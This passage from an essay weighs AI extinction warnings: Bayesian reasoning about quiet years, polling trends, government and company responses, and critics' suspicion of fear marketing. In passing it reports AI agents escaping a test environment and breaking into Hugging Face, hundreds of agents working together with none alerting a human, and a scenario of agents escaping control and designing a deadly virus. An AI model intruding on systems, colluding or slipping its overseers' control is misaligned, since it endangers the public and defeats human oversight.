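After ten quiet years she is less worried because she has learned from the record, though a pollster might call her numb. She still has reason to worry, since her estimate is 3.5 per cent a year. She would be wrong to drop the higher figure altogether, or to lose half her belief in it after only two quiet years.

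The calculation also separates trust in a claim from trust in the person who made it. After a quiet decade, the listener should somewhat doubt the judgement of a scientist who had insisted on 10 per cent a year. She has no reason to lose trust in one who had said 1 per cent, because he led her to expect a quiet decade. A clock reading includes no such prediction, so each listener has to supply her own and may blame the clock's makers when that prediction fails.

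Experience can raise or lower people's estimates of tornado risk, because people survive the storms that prove a warning right. Suppose the danger in the example were also a serious disaster that most people would survive. At the start of the ten years, the listener should have put the chance of at least one such disaster at about 37 per cent. If one happened, her belief in the higher risk would rise from 50 to 87 per cent. But if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would survive to revise their estimate upward. Everyone still able to judge the warnings has seen only years without a catastrophe, so the record can lower people's estimates but never raise them, even if the warnings are right.

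Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that observers tend to underestimate the rate of disasters that would have prevented them from existing. If they are right, even 28 per cent may be too low. But the listener can also learn from failures short of extinction, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A year in which AI agents escape a test environment doesn't count as a quiet year in the example, even though everyone survives.

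### Has concern about AI faded?

Answering this requires surveys that repeat the same question over several years, and Our World in Data notes that such comparable figures on AI are rare. One of the best sets comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

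| When | People surveyed | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The April and November figures come from YouGov (2023). The April figure was taken soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. MarketingProfs reported the low point in late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published both figures for 2025.

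Concern fell by ten points in the 20 months to December 2024, too much to be explained by sampling error, then recovered most of the loss over the next six months. Before the recovery, the drop was a good reason to think that repeated alarm had numbed people. Habituation is still possible, since it can fade when a signal changes, but the recovery shows that the public had not permanently stopped listening. The low reading also came a few weeks after a presidential election, when people had other things to think about.

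The series then divides along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. If repetition alone wore people down, we would expect concern to have fallen in both groups.

Broader concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. It was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, rose to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The increase coincided with both the arrival of ChatGPT and the extinction warnings, so it doesn't show that the warnings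 caused it. Three more years of warnings haven't reversed the increase, but people could still be growing tired of them while AI itself gives them new reasons for concern.

Two accounts of polling by the Seismic Foundation differ on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. According to a forum post, it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while Seismic itself describes it as steady at about 60 per cent. Both could be accurate if the questions differed. For example, far more people will agree that loss of control worries them than will choose it from a list as one of their main worries. A fall of 31 points would be about three times the largest change in YouGov's series. It would be strong evidence of fading concern, but only if the same question produced both the 67 and 36 per cent figures.

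### Three big numbers that don't make a trend

Recent headlines seem to show fear of extinction from AI rising fast. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned post on the blog SmarterArticles, reports that 53 per cent of Americans told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A Politico poll put the figure at 63 per cent in mid-September 2026, after a week of prominent warnings from people in the industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, put it at 73 per cent.

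The rise from 53 to 73 per cent could come entirely from the wording, because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked how likely destruction was. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in the Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A person who puts the chance at 5 per cent could call that a moderate risk but would hardly call it likely. Quinnipiac's wording was milder still, asking how concerned people were that future AI systems could "potentially threaten" human survival.

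SmarterArticles says of the September warnings that "the belief rose on cue". Repeated poll questions suggest a smaller effect. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. The September survey had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance.

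People were still listening, though. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, even though the main themes of the warning had been in the news for more than three years. The warnings came from new people and contained new details, which may have prevented habituation, as redesigning a security warning does.

The September polls also show little sign of the cry-wolf effect. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that only 26 per cent told Politico that AI leaders were issuing warnings as a marketing stunt. However, 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. A poll taken at a single point in time can't show whether failed warnings caused this distrust, and people have many other reasons to distrust the head of a technology company.

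Landymore calls the 17 per cent who were almost certain of destruction "quite fatalistic", but certainty is fatalism only if it also makes people give up. Politico could check by comparing their support for a pause with support among people who saw a significant risk. If they are fatalistic, they should support a pause less, even though they expect a worse outcome. The published split by vote offers only a hint. Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to be almost certain, but 44 per cent of Trump voters wanted a pause, against 58 per cent of Harris voters, so something besides belief in the danger affects what people want done.

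### Believing, worrying and ranking

Landymore's headline also describes belief in a danger as terror. A person can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity and then not think about it again for a month. Most Americans in the surveys Fiske reviewed responded to nuclear war in much the same way.

Some beliefs about AI risk are also loosely held. In the October 2025 YouGov survey, 61 per cent thought AI was likely to improve but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025), and 63 per cent thought it was likely to advance beyond human control (SmarterArticles). At least 24 per cent must have said both. The two views are compatible, since a system needn't be cleverer than people to escape their control, but some of these respondents probably agreed with each statement without considering the other.

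YouGov's follow-up survey in April 2023 covered nine possible causes of human extinction. Sixty-six per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons, 46 per cent from AI, which ranked fifth, and 25 per cent from an alien invasion. Only 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. Naming a cause seems to make people more concerned, so these figures partly reflect how the question was worded.

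Everyday worry is harder to find in the polls, because asking people how concerned they are doesn't show how often they think about the subject. Worry about one's own job is a closer measure. In the YouGov data, 35 per cent of American workers were concerned that AI could eliminate their job or reduce their hours in both July 2023 and June 2025, while concern about extinction fell and rose again between those dates. More recently, job worries may have increased. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of employed people concerned that AI would make their job obsolete fell from 24 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2025, then rose to 30 per cent in March 2026.

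A British survey supports the same conclusion. During the week of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, when newspapers were full of warnings about human survival, only 18 per cent of Britons said survival was the first thing they thought of when AI came up. Half thought first of its impact on everyday life, such as jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that these figures were essentially the same as in an earlier survey, so the burst of coverage had evidently not changed what AI brought to mind.

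Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. After adjusting the sample to match the population, they estimated that 9 per cent would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons. When YouGov had asked people to choose from a list the year before, about 17 per cent picked AI, even though people chose fewer items on average. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly. Comparing the two results would make concern appear to have nearly halved, when only the method had changed. The Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys, which used an open question each time, show concern rising.

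AI now ranks high among Americans' fears, but not mainly because of extinction. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* describes Chapman University's survey from spring 2026, before the warnings that September. AI harming the political process came third, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Fears of AI reached the top ten for the first time, which is the opposite of what we would expect if repeated alarm had generally numbed people. However, a fear can rise in the rankings because others have faded, and asking several questions about AI gives it more chances to reach the top ten.

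SmarterArticles argues the opposite, citing a Gallup survey from March 2026 that measured how much Americans worried about 16 national problems and didn't include AI. Gallup chose the list and respondents couldn't add to it, so AI's absence doesn't support the blog's inference that people don't volunteer AI as a concern. The blog also cites the march of about 300 people in London as proof that belief hasn't led to action, but the march took place in February, more than six months before the warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them.

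The newer worries about AI have not displaced each other either. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes an Associated Press poll published on the same day as Politico's. In the AP poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Concern about extinction had also risen among liberals. Under a strict version of the finite pool, one of these concerns should have fallen as the other grew.

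### How to test the clocks themselves

The polls above were about AI, not clocks, so they can't show whether people have grown tired of the Bulletin's announcements. A researcher could investigate this by comparing searches for the clock, and the number of news stories about it, in the weeks around each announcement. The Bulletin moved the hand in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026 and left it in place in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024. If people are habituating, the peaks in searches and stories should get smaller from year to year, with some recovery when the hand moves. If the peaks depend mostly on whether there is a war or a crisis that January, the attention may come from the news rather than the clock.

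Such records would measure only attention. Someone might search for the clock to mock it, and an editor can run the story every year for readers who no longer believe it. To detect a cry-wolf effect, pollsters would need to ask the same people every January whether they trust the Bulletin's judgement and what they had expected to happen after the previous reading.

IMD's clock is harder to study because its announcements have no fixed date and often follow AI news that might worry people anyway. YouGov's measure of extinction concern rose by seven points between December 2024 and June 2025. IMD moved its clock once in that period, in February. Concern was one point higher in the March poll than in the poll before the move, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no change.

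## Have public alarms changed AI policy, and whom do they serve?

Polls can show whether an alarm reached the public. In defending the Doomsday Clock, Krauss also expected worried citizens to press their governments, and governments to respond. Two rounds of public warnings about AI and extinction, in 2023 and 2026, preceded visible action by governments and companies. Many of the people raising the alarm in both rounds also built AI, so critics asked what they stood to gain.

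### From one sentence to Bletchley Park

The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 had modest aims. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists two, which were to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the hope of moving the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, was more ambitious. In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he argued that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort over AI.

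The statement achieved its modest aims within five months. On 26 October 2023, the British prime minister quoted it word for word and said leaders had a responsibility to take such risks seriously when the developers themselves warned of them (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the following week he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park.

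But Sunak had already heard the warning in private. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and that they discussed dangers including "existential threats". All three later signed the statement. By the time of the meeting, his government had also committed £100 million to a taskforce on AI. The statement may have helped him most by giving him hundreds of experts to quote, since a prime minister who says on his own authority that AI might wipe out humanity risks more ridicule.

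After quoting the statement, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over the risk, noted that some experts think it will never happen, and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. His new institute would test models for social harms such as bias as well as for extreme risks.

The agreement at Bletchley was milder still. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not use the word "extinction". They promised research, cooperation and further summits, and took on no binding duties. AI companies agreed to give governments early access to their models, though with few details, according to *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited,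 but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023). *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the summit as giving prominence to long-term risks and making a substantive contribution to governing AI.

The same warnings led to a different policy in the United States. ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's talk of doomsday with President Biden's executive order, issued that week, which dealt with more tangible problems. Each government seems to have fitted the warnings into plans it already had. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety and to attract AI companies, and a testing institute served both purposes. The alarm probably influenced what he talked about and may have helped him justify the institute, which outlasted his government, but it did not lead him to impose new duties on anyone.

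### From "Pacing the Frontier" to the White House

The second round began on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". At launch, 1,134 people had signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. In the supportive commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi also reads the letter as a request for a way to coordinate later.

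On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.) Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

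Coxon's warning drew 142 million views within two days, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for his colleagues.

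林 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *AI 滅世在即* that Amodei promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic to check what it was doing, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI soon followed. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

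### Would the incidents have been enough?

The warnings may not explain this sequence, because OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that July. A politician who called for new rules in September might have been responding to Coxon, to the break-in, or to both. Researchers call it confounding when two possible causes occur together, so that the timing of the effect cannot show which one produced it.

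Earlier warnings offer a limited comparison with Coxon's. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg, who collected these figures, concludes that the argument itself does not obviously explain the difference in reach, and he considers several other explanations.

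| Explanation for the response in September | In its favour | Against it, or still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | AI agents had recently attacked a real company | The July letter also followed the break-in, but the big public reaction came in September |
| Support from serving staff | Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon | Senior people had made similar claims for years |
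| Anger over data centres | Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026 | People can oppose a data centre without fearing extinction |
| A cascade | People may believe a claim more because they keep seeing it | A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one |

More figures support the data-centre explanation than any other. Before Coxon's post, 64 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity bills. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly 130 billion dollars, in the first quarter of the year. People already annoyed with AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst about them.

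Lichtenberg also reads too much into the view count, treating it as more than 100 million accounts on X signalling that people can now discuss extinction openly. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so one person can generate several views, including while sharing the post to mock it.

Separating the effect of the warning from that of the break-in would require four cases: a warning alone, an incident alone, both, and neither. Leike's and Sharma's warnings come closest to a warning alone, and September 2026 is a case of both. There is no clean example of a serious incident without anyone talking about extinction. An experiment could create one by showing people different versions of a news report. Engagious' dial tests came close to this, but the two scripts differed in several ways.

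The incident also helped to cause the warnings, which makes it even harder to tell whether the warnings changed policy. If Anna's smoke detector goes off and she calls the fire brigade, the fire and the detector both contributed to the call, but the detector made a difference only if she wouldn't otherwise have noticed the smoke in time. Likewise, warnings that AI could kill everyone made a difference only if officials wouldn't have acted on the break-in without them.

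Some of them acted without needing that argument. Fortune (2026) reports that, before the July letter, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because of its capabilities. Both measures were stricter than anything in the September accord. Science and Culture mentions a letter in which Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from Altman about recent security lapses, particularly the Hugging Face break-in.

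The warnings are more likely to have contributed to the company pledges, which came four days after Coxon's post. But founders and chief scientists had already signed the July letter in a personal capacity, so their companies may have been moving that way anyway. The alarm most plausibly affected the pledges' timing and publicity. It is less likely to have shaped the content of the accord, which deals with companies' own controls, whereas the July letter's signatories had requested international tools.

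### Taking extinction to Parliament

ControlAI, a British non-profit, lobbies politicians directly. Its staff meet legislators, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to support a short statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The statement cites the 2023 warning by scientists and executives as evidence. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, wrote in May 2025 that she had met more than 70 legislators since late 2024 and that few were well informed about the risk.

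In December 2025 The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed the campaign, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. This is better evidence of direct influence than Sunak's speech, because ControlAI made a specific request and the parliamentarians publicly agreed to it. It also shows that an argument that works poorly on a leaflet can work well in a private meeting, where a politician has time to ask questions.

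The campaign does not show that extinction was the best argument for those meetings. Legislators who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, and ControlAI had no comparison group that heard only about fraud or lost jobs. Signing a statement also commits a legislator to less than voting for a bill does. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, so the campaigners were asking the government to keep that promise. When the hundredth parliamentarian signed, Labour had been in office for well over a year without introducing the bill.

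After Coxon's post, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Earlier lobbying may have helped lead to both, but the timing is equally consistent with a response to Coxon's warning and the security incidents.

### When a threat justifies exceptional measures

In political science, the theory of securitisation, named by Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues, describes what happens when a speaker declares that something valuable, such as a nation, faces an existential threat. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy, censorship or emergency powers. Until then, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

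The theory concerns what the words allow people to do, whether or not the danger is real. For example, a government may use a deadly epidemic as a reason to postpone an election it could have held safely.

Juha Vuori, a Finnish political scientist, applied securitisation theory to the Doomsday Clock in a 2010 Security Dialogue article, "A Timely Prophet?". He treated the clock as a way to make securitising moves with a picture, on behalf of humanity instead of one nation. The case is unusual because the scientists who set the clock command no army and cannot declare an emergency. They have to persuade governments, which they often blame for the danger. They can also move the hand back to signal that the danger has receded and that ordinary politics may be enough.

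Securitisation helps explain how Sunak could repeat the extinction statement and act on it so little. He accepted that the danger belonged on the agenda, then reassured the public and declined to regulate. In Vuori's terms, the signatories had made a securitising move, but the prime minister did not treat it as grounds for exceptional measures. The 2026 accord is similar, since a voluntary agreement needs no special powers. The suspension of Anthropic's models looks more like an exceptional measure, but officials used existing export controls without first having to win an argument about extinction.

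Campaigners therefore have reason to worry even if they persuade governments. A government that believed AI threatened the nation's survival might sign a treaty, but it might equally take over the leading laboratories, classify their safety research and try to build superintelligence before a rival could.

### Could the clock help to cause a catastrophe?

An academic essay that The Conversation (2018) published, and that Scientific American also carried, makes a related charge against the Doomsday Clock itself. Its author respects the Bulletin and considers the dangers real, but wants the magazine to retire the clock. The argument runs from a picture to a war:

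1. A clock suggests that history is heading for disaster, since time only moves forward.
2. This encourages helplessness and general panic.
3. Each announcement prompts news stories full of mushroom clouds and dictators, which make readers feel that their country is under threat.
4. People who feel threatened may accept a pre-emptive attack, which makes war more likely.

The first two steps are reasonable worries, although the clock's hand has moved back several times. The author cites a popular Google search for what happens when the clock reaches midnight as evidence that it has gained "causal powers" in the public mind. But people may just be curious, as someone can ask what happens when a fuel gauge reaches empty without thinking that the gauge uses up the petrol.

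People need a particular enemy in mind to support a pre-emptive attack, but the Bulletin generally blames several governments at once. The essay's example of a newspaper identifying an enemy is the Daily Star, which illustrated a North Korean strike on London. But the newspaper's editors chose that picture, and they could have used it after any missile test. The film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear attack in far more detail than a clock does, but it didn't change their views on defence spending.

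There is little historical evidence for the final step. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the hand stood at seven minutes to midnight, further away than during most of the 1950s. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine* also notes that the clock moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite near misses. In January 2018 the hand stood at two minutes, partly because of threats between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, and five months later the two men met in Singapore. These cases show no sign of a large effect, though they cannot rule out a small one.

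The author also acknowledges that the clock may once have prompted leaders to step back from war. Skepticism that a picture of a clock can bring about peace should apply equally to the idea that it can start a war.

The argument is more plausible when it concerns how other people use a warning. Coxon told Fox News that an AI arms race would be disastrous and that countries had no choice but to cooperate. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* reproduces the programme's post advertising the interview, which was headed "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON". A viewer who remembers that heading but forgets Coxon's call for cooperation may want their own country to get the weapon first.

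### Does danger advertise the product?

People have suspected the motives behind these warnings from the start. On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, had signed the March letter calling for a pause but not the extinction statement. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes him asking people who fear extinction, "why are you working on this at all?"

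By September 2026, more money was at stake. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares at a price that could value it at two trillion dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* similarly argued that claims about the danger of an unreleased Anthropic model might build excitement for a product that wasn't ready. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx also warned readers against treating the industry as a trustworthy guide to its own future.

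Marcus's own criticism that month was different and harder to answer. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that many people at these companies believe what they say. But he thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that a technology could end the world conclude that it must be worth owning. If he is right, sincere warnings could help the companies as much as cynical ones.

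Marcus offers no figures that separate this effect from the appeal of growing sales and impressive demonstrations to investors. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, yet the company spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI afterwards. When technology leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, an index of American chip shares fell by nearly 6 per cent, according to a headline linked from the report by 林. The fall doesn't refute Marcus either, since a slowdown would hurt chipmakers even if investors admired Anthropic more.

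Critics also suspect that alarm leads to rules that favour established companies, which can pay for auditors and lawyers more easily than start-ups can. But the effect depends on the rule. The California bill that Newsom vetoed covered only the largest models, so it would have burdened the leading companies most. A limit on the pace of frontier development might even help smaller rivals catch up. The Bletchley summit produced no binding rules, so it gave established companies no protection from competitors.

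There is better evidence that the warnings bring influence to the people who issue them. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says that AI companies have set the terms of the debate by presenting themselves as the only people who understand the technology. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that news reports present both enthusiasts and alarmists from the industry as experts and put other critics into a "sceptics box". Three chief executives discussed existential threats with Sunak in May 2023, and five months later he praised their companies for giving Britain privileged access to their models. A government that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, though none of this shows that the executives exaggerated the threats.

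Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that marketing may explain some of the warnings. She advised the public to be wary of companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk". She compared their executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis, who gambled mostly with other people's lives. In this comparison the companies are reckless, but the danger can still be real, since reckless bankers helped cause the crash.

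### What a speaker's interest proves

Many of the people who warn about AI have no AI company to promote, so it is hard to explain all the warnings as advertising. The 2023 signatories included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Alan Robock, a climate scientist, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Coxon gave up his job. Scientists and campaigners may still gain attention or grants from their warnings, and Marcus thinks that people who warn of doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars.

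People who stand to gain from a warning can also be right. Suppose an engineer who sells ovens on commission tells Anna that her old one is a fire risk. His commission is a good reason for her to get a second opinion, but it doesn't justify using the oven until she has one.

A warning from an AI company with a commercial interest in alarm can still be evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than an independent scientist's. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the company would warn the public 90 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings also make its product look impressive. The scientist would warn 60 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 10 per cent if it weren't. A listener who starts at a 50 per cent chance of serious danger should move to 60 per cent after hearing only the company's warning (0.9 / (0.9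 + 0.6)), but to about 86 per cent after hearing only the scientist's (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)).

A long list of signatures should also be given less weight than its length suggests. If some scientists signed mainly because respected colleagues had, a hundred names are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. Signatures from people who examined the arguments themselves are stronger evidence, but a reader can't tell which those are.

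This leaves Marcus's question of why anyone would build something they think could kill everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual answer in describing the July letter. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, yet keep going because stopping alone would put it behind without removing the danger. By this reasoning, which is also convenient for a company to believe, it can consistently fear the technology, build it and ask the government to restrain everyone.

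Actions that go against a company's interests are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements are. A company that believes its own warnings should accept rules that delay its products and give outside evaluators enough access to publish findings it dislikes. The September 2026 pledges could become such evidence if the evaluators turn out to be independent in practice.

### Audrey Tang's clock

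Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, signed the 2023 statement and counts Coxon and Hubinger as friends. A week after Coxon's post, Tang (2026) wrote *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, which asks for specific changes. The clock appears only in the title, and Tang does not say what time it shows or who set it. Tang uses it to suggest that people can move the hand back.

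Tang's main proposal is shared international rules. Tang thinks voluntary promises will fail because whoever stops first lets a less scrupulous rival pull ahead. The model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. In Tang's account, investors forced managers to switch refrigerants only once the treaty had set an end date. The comparison supports the case for binding rules, but the chemicals had substitutes that did much the same job. Governments may find it harder to give up the most powerful AI systems if those systems have no substitutes.

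Tang also suggests that, in the meantime, readers use small models for everyday tasks, including ones that run on a phone without an internet connection, and stay free to switch. Tang's second suggestion is to have more than one person present when an AI system works, for example by bringing it into a group chat, so that anyone who notices a problem can call a halt. This draws on the July break-in, in which hundreds of agents worked together and none tried to alert a human.

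This gives people a response they can carry out, which is the part of Witte's model of fear appeals that a clock reading leaves out. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. Coxon had called for international cooperation, which Anna can't arrange, but she could switch to a small model this afternoon. It is much less certain that switching would lower the risk of extinction, because the leading companies can keep building large models without her business.

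Despite the title's countdown, Tang would rather talk about steering AI and does not want to slow everything down. In *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (Tang, 2026), from an interview with a Japanese television programme, Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang says translation software, a bicycle, should keep improving quickly, while computing power meant for systems that nobody understands should go to safer uses. Elsewhere Tang has argued that concentrating too much on one form of extinction doesn't tell people where they want to go, and that a society better at cooperating would also be better at averting disasters.

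## What would inform people better than a clock?

Tang's suggestions give Anna something to do, but she can't judge whether switching to a smaller model would help until she knows what the danger is. A person who understood AI risk could answer five questions:

- Which harms? Fraud, job losses, an engineered pandemic and a loss of human control are separate dangers.
- By what route? She could describe some of the steps between a company releasing a model and people getting hurt.
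- How likely, and on whose estimate?
- How uncertain is that estimate, and how far do experts disagree?
- What could anyone do about it?

Even without further detail, someone who knows that many researchers see some chance of an AI catastrophe, but that their estimates range from almost zero to more than 50%, knows more about its likelihood than they could learn from any clock reading.

### What people know now

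Most people start with a poor understanding of AI. In the autumn of 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether chatbots such as ChatGPT work by making predictions, following a fixed set of rules or replicating the human brain. Only 24 per cent correctly chose prediction, even though they could earn half a euro or dollar for the right answer. Random guessing would have produced about 33 per cent, so many people probably had mistaken beliefs about the technology and were not simply guessing. About 12 per cent knew roughly how many industrial robots their country has for every 1,000 workers, and most guessed too high.

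Neither question tests whether people understand the risks. Someone can know that a chatbot predicts words without knowing whether it could help a terrorist make a virus. People also had views on the technology without knowing how it works. Sixty-six per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

The public and experts also expect different things from AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments over the next ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts rated these developments less risky than the public did (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). The public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did.

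By contrast, the public considers smaller disasters less likely than experts do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert answered 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

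If both findings hold more widely, a clock near midnight emphasizes a danger that the public already rates higher than experts do, without informing people about the more ordinary disasters they may underrate. But the two studies used different samples and different kinds of expert, and Brauner and colleagues recruited many of their experts through their own academic contacts. Experts can also be wrong, so the public isn't necessarily mistaken when it disagrees with them.

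### One risk in four formats

Suppose someone believes there is a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, which is close to the estimate Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026. The chance of surviving all ten years is then 90 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 98.95 per cent, so the yearly risk is about 1.05 per cent.

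| Format | How it might express this belief | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | "Ten minutes to midnight" | The people who set it think the danger is close | Both percentages, the period and the route |
| Verbal phrase | "A serious risk of human extinction" | The event, and that the speaker thinks it matters | How likely it is, and by when |
| Percentage | "A 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within ten years" | The event, the period and the strength of the belief | The route, the reasons and who disagrees |
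| Scenario | A story in which AI agents escape a company's control and design a deadly virus | The route, and the points at which someone could have stopped it | How likely it is |

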